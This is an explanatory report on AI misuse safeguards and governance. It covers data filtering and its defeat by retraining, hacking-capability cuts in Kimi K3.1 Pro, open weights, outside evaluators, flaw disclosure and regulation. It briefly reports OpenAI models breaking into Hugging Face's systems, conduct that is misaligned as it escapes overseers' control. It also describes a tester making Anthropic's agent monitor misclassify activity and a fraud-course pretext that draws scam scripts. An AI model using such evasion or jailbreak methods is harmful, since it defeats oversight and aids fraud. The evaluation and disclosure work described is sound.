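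Filtered models also gained no dangerous knowledge from harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles. The same training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful material. An airline that fine-tunes a filtered model on booking conversations is therefore unlikely to give it dangerous knowledge by accident.

However, filtered models could use dangerous information that someone else supplied. They answered well when each question came with a relevant scientific abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the safeguards, even in combination, held against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model which only repeats search results may not help a person much, since that person could do the same search. It might still help someone who could not understand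 the results alone.

Partial filtering may achieve very little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology text and halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without the same reduction.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions why the *Deep Ignorance* models were so hard to retrain. Two sets of weights can give identical answers but learn at different speeds. After 293 steps of retraining, a filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training material and an unfiltered one reached 68.9%. When the researchers first rescaled some of the filtered model's weights, without changing its answers, it reached 69.3%. Some of the protection therefore came from how the weights happened to be scaled, which an attacker could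 change. Filtering still forces an attacker to find the missing material and train on it, but the barrier may be lower than the original tests suggested.

Other researchers are trying to make removed knowledge harder to restore through retraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of pretraining and also trained the model to become worse at predicting such text. With both steps, a model with one billion weights needed over 20 times as much retraining to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone. The experiment used medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous subjects. Nobody yet knows whether the method works on models a thousand times larger.

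### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of Kimi K3, and reported how much a filter had reduced the model's hacking ability. The company had noticed this ability rising steadily during the later stages of training. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It filtered out both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

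Moonshot then had models attack recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. A model succeeded if it took control of the program within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
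| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still scored 47.7 points higher than Kimi K3, which is 83% of the 57.2-point lead it would have had without the cuts. The higher failure rate could matter to an attacker who needs to exploit one particular flaw, but it matters much less to one who will use any flaw that works.

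Hacking is harder to filter out than facts about viruses because it depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The company was also further training a model that already had some hacking ability, so its result does not show what filtering from the start would achieve. Fraud would be even harder to filter out, because a scam script requires only ordinary persuasive language.

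In July 2026, British and American government testers tested Kimi K3 on AISI's 32-step simulated attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed 17 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's newer, better protected cyber ranges.

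*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That difference could easily be chance. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model completed the hardest range, and none of the networks had people defending it.

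Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The release met that standard, since two newer OpenAI models had completed the range that Kimi could not. But Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, while Moonshot has made a similar ability available to anyone who can run Kimi. Moonshot's rule limits how capable its open models can be relative to the best closed ones, but does not account for how many people already had access to that ability.

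### The argument over releasing weights

Seger and colleagues accept that open-source software has done much more good than harm. When anyone can read a program's code, many people look for flaws, and its maintainers can usually fix them and send out an update. Seger and colleagues argue that highly capable models differ because attackers can remove the safeguards, add dangerous abilities and study the weights to find new exploits. Flaws in a model also take longer to understand and are harder to fix, and the fixes may never reach the products that others have built on it. The paper concludes that the risks of open-sourcing some future models would outweigh the benefits, at least at first.

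Seger and colleagues also think developers can provide many of the benefits in other ways. A staged release gives access to a small group first and widens it as evidence accumulates. Structured access lets researchers and auditors examine a model more closely than ordinary customers can, while the developer keeps the weights. They suggest giving the public a say in how companies develop and release AI, to spread control over it. They admit each alternative has shortcomings. The most obvious problem with structured access is that the company decides who may look for faults in its product and can stop them at any time.

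Open weights can allow research that API access does not. After O'Brien and colleagues published their models from *Deep Ignorance*, other researchers rescaled the weights and found that some of the models' resistance to retraining came from how the weights' values were arranged. Some of AISI's own safety research also requires access to weights.

Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large companies. As AISI notes, an organisation can run one privately, adapt it, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. A security team that had built its work around Fable 5 in June 2026 lost the model overnight. Open models can also be much cheaper, which helps attackers as much as defenders. One run on AISI's simulated network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although Opus got further.

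Moonshot's main argument for open weights is that more organisations could defend themselves by checking their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The argument is good when the threat is hacking, because a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it. But a rural hospital with one IT worker may not have the time or hardware to find and repair flaws, and attackers can use the same model to search for them. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because people cannot patch their bodies as they patch software.

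The argument that a company achieves little by withholding a model depends on how soon a rival's model will match it. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of the research organisation Epoch AI puts the gap at six to seven months. AISI's December results suggest the gap has stayed about the same. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

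A delay of a few months can still be valuable because companies with early access to the strongest closed models can use them to find and repair flaws before everyone has the same ability. One developer can't preserve that delay by withholding its weights if others release theirs, so this argument supports common rules more than releasing everything. Small increases from successive open releases can also add up, as Wallace and colleagues warn.

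Seger and colleagues wanted governments to set such rules for the riskiest models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved much of what regulators would need, including realistic tests of tampering, methods for staged release and ways to monitor open models in use. In October 2026, shortly before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. Baptista reports that the draft was still open for public comment. Its effect on open models will depend partly on whether officials count a general coding model that is also good at hacking as one of the restricted tools.

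## Outside testers, disclosure and the power to stop a release

A developer that keeps its weights private can correct a flaw after release, but only if someone finds the flaw and someone with authority acts on it. Suppose a tester reports that a chatbot wrote a telephone scam script in 12 of 20 attempts. The finding is credible if the tester provides the model version, all 20 attempts and the rule for counting a success, so that a second tester can repeat the work. The tester should also explain how much the script would help a scammer who already has a search engine.

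Even careful testing can mislead the public if a company releases only the results it likes. Readers therefore need to know what the tester could examine and for how long, who paid, and who could have stopped publication.

### Who tests, and on what terms

The table compares the usual arrangements. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's.

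| Tester | Access | Time | Right to publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Potentially everything, including unfinished models | Ongoing, but often short before a launch | The company decides | The developer |
| Hired contractor | Whatever the contract allows | Usually days or weeks | Usually needs the client's consent | The developer |
| Government institute | Some models before release, sometimes without filters | Short before a launch, longer afterwards | The institute decides, within secrecy rules and its agreements with companies | Taxpayers |
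| Embedded evaluator | Close to an employee's | Days to months so far | Varies, and the company can usually redact | Varies; METR took no payment for its longest assessment |
| Unpaid researcher | The public product, or open weights | As long as the account lasts | Needs nobody's consent, but runs some legal risk | The researcher, a university or a grant |

In-house testers have the most access, but they report to the company that wants to launch the product. Contractors want the client to hire them again. Unpaid researchers can publish unfavorable results, but they have the same access as any customer. If a filter blocks their requests, they learn little about the model behind it.

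Developers accept that outside assessments are useful. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says they can confirm a company's safety claims, bring independent methods and supply missing expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when to use them.

A developer can fund outside research without controlling the results. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes the External Red Team Alliance, which the company announced in July 2026. Microsoft has made gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on what they study or produce. It is also building a network of specialists who will join its red team for work that needs a particular language or field of expertise. A laboratory that hopes for a second gift may still hesitate to embarrass Microsoft. The announcement gives the laboratories no special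 access to models and does not specify whether the specialists may publish what they find.

Testers and developers also keep secrets from each other. A developer that sees the test questions could train its model to pass them, and a government may have biology questions that are classified. The developer does not want to hand over the weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which Google let outsiders test a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but could not see their prompts. The partners published the method but no scores. An earlier demonstration with Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and only five rows of sample biology data. These trials show that the method can work on a small scale, but they have not yet produced a public finding about a dangerous model.

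### Working inside the company

Most outside testers send requests to a model through an API and never see the monitoring around it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that some risks are visible only from inside. Their main example comes from March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the software that watches AI agents inside Anthropic. The tester could change a single setting to make the software misclassify an agent's activity as something it did not need to check. The tester also found that nothing was monitoring the helper agents that other agents start, a fault Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours.

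METR has since done several more reviews, and their terms have differed a great deal.

| Review in 2026 | Effort | What METR could examine | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, July–August | Six days on site, with Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, but not the model itself | OpenAI could redact nearly all non-public information |
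| Anthropic's report on misalignment, October | "Relatively lightweight" | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| The pace of AI research at Anthropic, August–October | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews, with limits on systems and unreleased models | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

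The last review took roughly 27 person-weeks, nine times as much as the March pilot. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even this team lacked unrestricted access.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see which evidence is missing but have to take METR's word for what it contained.

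METR has tried other ways to make its dealings with Anthropic visible. When it reviewed a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted version and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of another review, the original and one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make to its report. Readers could compare the two to see what had changed.

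These reviews mostly concern how a company's internally used models might misbehave, so they are precedents for misuse testing more than examples of it, but the method would transfer well. An embedded evaluator could open accounts as a scammer would, then follow the flagged conversations through the company's review queue to see how many the staff discard and how long the rest wait. Someone outside the company would learn only whether the account was closed. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that working on site could make tests of dangerous capabilities safer, since the developer would not have to send an unprotected model over the internet.

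Preparing for outsiders can itself turn up problems. Anthropic found the last of its four break-ins while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

### Can a guest be a check?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

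Anthropic answered part of this criticism a month later, on 15 October, when it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. The objection about authority still applies, because Anthropic can end the arrangement.

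The objection about independence is harder to judge. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and Anthropic let them publish. In November, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably have been more lenient about the threshold. But neither review stopped a launch, so nobody knows how METR or Anthropic would behave if a review threatened to stop one.

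Charnock and colleagues propose borrowing some protections from other industries. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Evaluators could accept a similar delay, rotate between companies and refuse any payment that depends on their conclusions. So few people are qualified that banning anyone who has ever had ties to an AI company would leave almost nobody to do the work.

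A developer's right to block publication can make serious faults look rarer than they are. Suppose outsiders complete ten reviews and four find serious faults. If developers block three of those four, the public sees seven reports, and the apparent rate of serious faults falls from 40% to 14%. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause under which a company could withhold a review's findings but not the fact that it took place. Readers would then know that three reports were missing, but not what was in them. Charnock and colleagues recommend going further, with detailed reports at least every three months and redactions only for sensitive information.

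### Whom to tell about a flaw

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before making it public. A researcher who finds an ordinary software flaw tells the company that makes the product, agrees on a date with it and publishes once customers can install a fix. This shortens the time during which attackers know about the flaw but customers have no defence against it.

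The scam script is a more complicated case because the tester got it by claiming to teach a course on fraud awareness, and the same story may also work on models from five other companies. Telling only one developer would leave the others exposed, as Google's models were to a data-extraction flaw that OpenAI had already patched. The tester has to try the story on each model to find out which ones are affected, but some developers may forbid that.

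To address this problem, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems, programmes at each developer to receive the reports, and a shared way of passing a report to everyone it affects. The tester would file one report, and a coordinator would send it to all six developers and could also send it to downstream companies. The airline, for example, could then warn its staff or limit what its assistant does while it waits for the developer's correction.

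A coordinator would also have to decide whom to trust with the details. Every extra recipient can leak them, and a small company may have no one who can handle a report about biological weapons. The coordinator could tell all developers what kind of flaw exists, and send the prompt that exploits it only to those whose models are vulnerable.

Reporting a flaw privately before publishing it helps less when a model's weights are open. The developer can warn the companies that host the model, but people can keep their own unpatched copies however long the tester waits. The tester may therefore have reason never to publish the exact prompt that exposes the flaw.

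What to withhold depends on which part of the finding is dangerous. A tester can usually publish the type of request, the models affected, the number of attempts and whether the correction worked, then publish the exact prompt once developers have had time to respond. Whether to publish the model's answer depends on its content. A scam script differs little from many that already exist, but instructions for handling a dangerous virus stay dangerous after the developer has fixed the filter. The tester should not publish those instructions and should send them only to someone qualified to judge them.

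Other researchers can't check a finding that a tester keeps secret. The tester can reduce this problem by having a second expert repeat the work in private and by stating what the public version leaves out, as METR does with redactions. Secrecy is also harder to justify once criminals are using the method, since the people they target need a warning.

The dispute over Fable 5 shows the problem with uncoordinated disclosure. Officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes, which is too little time for a developer to check that a flaw exists, let alone fix it.

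### Protection for testers who act in good faith

A researcher who asks for 20 scam scripts looks like a scammer to an account monitor. If the monitor works, the researcher loses the account, and perhaps months of other work with it. The researcher may also have broken the developer's terms of use and could be sued.

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and a technical one protects their accounts from suspension. The legal kind has a model in conventional security, where the US agency CISA has recommended that organisations publish a policy on reporting flaws, treat research that follows the policy as authorised and promise not to take legal action.

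Developers have reason to be cautious, because criminals can claim to be testers, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. A promise to protect anyone who claims to be a tester would also protect attackers. Charnock and colleagues favour a safe harbour for embedded evaluators but think the main difficulty is setting its boundaries, because it must cover legitimate tests without excusing conduct outside the agreed limits.

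A company can keep a promise not to sue researchers much more easily than a promise not to suspend their accounts. It can decide whether to sue months later, when it knows whether the person reported the flaw, kept the output private and avoided targeting real people. It has to decide whether to suspend an account within hours or minutes, before any report exists. Researchers could register in advance, with a university or another independent body vouching for them. That would help academics more than skilled amateurs without an institution, who have found many of the most important jailbreaks. A quick appeal to someone outside the enforcement team would help both groups.

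Conditions can also be too strict. A developer might insist on reviewing every finding before publication and then take a year to do it. A fixed deadline would prevent this if the tester could publish once it passed.

For now, outside testers' protection depends on what each developer promises. The draft US guidelines, NIST AI 800-1, encourage companies to protect good-faith researchers but do not require it. Charnock and colleagues treat a safe harbour as a term for evaluators to negotiate in their contracts, which does not help researchers without one. A developer's promise also cannot bind prosecutors, or another company whose systems a tester enters by mistake.

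### What the rules require

The legal duties differ from one place to another, and few of them concern outside testing.

| Rule | Legal force | Role for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | The Act is binding; signing the code is voluntary | Signatories undertake to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Companies must describe how they use outside assessors, but need not hire an auditor |
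| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding | Large developers must have an independent audit every year |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors |

The code of practice gives companies a way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. A developer that does not sign it must still comply with the Act, but can try to show compliance in other ways. The code's provision on outside evaluators is therefore stronger than an ordinary pledge but weaker than a law that explicitly covers them.

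SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Most everyday misuse, such as telephone fraud, falls outside the law because it would rarely reach the threshold for catastrophe.

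Under SB 315, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law, including the duty to publish a framework. An audit would expose a company that promised to test for biological misuse and did not, but it would be much less useful against one that had promised very little.

The White House Accord covers more of the work but has no legal force. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

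- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether anyone has fixed the problems found.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that problems are fixed.

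According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

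A company could meet all these dates and learn very little. The deadline is for hiring an auditor, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audit. None of the dated commitments requires publishing the results. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), the parties have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor. If fraud is not among them, the controls may never cover the scam script.

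The accord also leaves the depth of the audit open. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of a particular system to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. It finds that even the best current assessments lack features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. An audit at the lowest level would apparently satisfy the accord.

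No one enforces the accord either. It creates no new regulatory requirements, so no agency can fine a signatory for missing a date. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Supporters can answer that a voluntary agreement took effect at once, while a law might take years. The signatories also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and six public promises with dates are easier to check than a general commitment to safety. But a company that breaks a promise risks only its reputation, and the promises don't cover developers that did not sign, such as Microsoft and Moonshot.

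### Who can delay a release

The company that develops a model usually decides whether to delay or withhold it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI has held models back until they met its standards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI also "temporarily slowed model development" after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, a step it said came at great cost. In each case, the company chose the delay and bore its cost. This makes the delays credible signs of concern, but a company under more commercial pressure could have chosen differently on the same evidence.

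A board can overrule managers who want to launch. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Charnock and colleagues name that committee, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as places to take a serious finding when managers do not act. They propose that evaluators report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to a government. METR does not mention such a procedure in its account of its March pilot. Anthropic fixed the monitoring fault anyway, but the repair was quick and inexpensive. A finding that required a month's delay would be a harder test of whether the company acts on what evaluators report.

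Governments can act against a company's wishes. In June 2026 the US government used an export control order to force Fable 5 offline. The AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the market. The American order shows that a government can act within hours, and before it and the company agree on what the evidence means.

Outside testers have no comparable power. In the Fable case, an outside finding led to a withdrawal, but it came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic whose calls senior officials answered. An unpaid researcher could have reported the same finding by email, but would have had to wait for a response.

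Testers can have more influence by starting earlier. To act on a finding made just before a launch, the company has to give up a date it has already planned around. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can test a model at intermediate stages of its training while the developer continues its work, so that problems are found when it is still fairly easy to make changes. They also want developers to respond publicly to each recommendation, with a timetable for those they accept and reasons for those they refuse. A company could then still release a model against an evaluator's advice, as long as it explained why.
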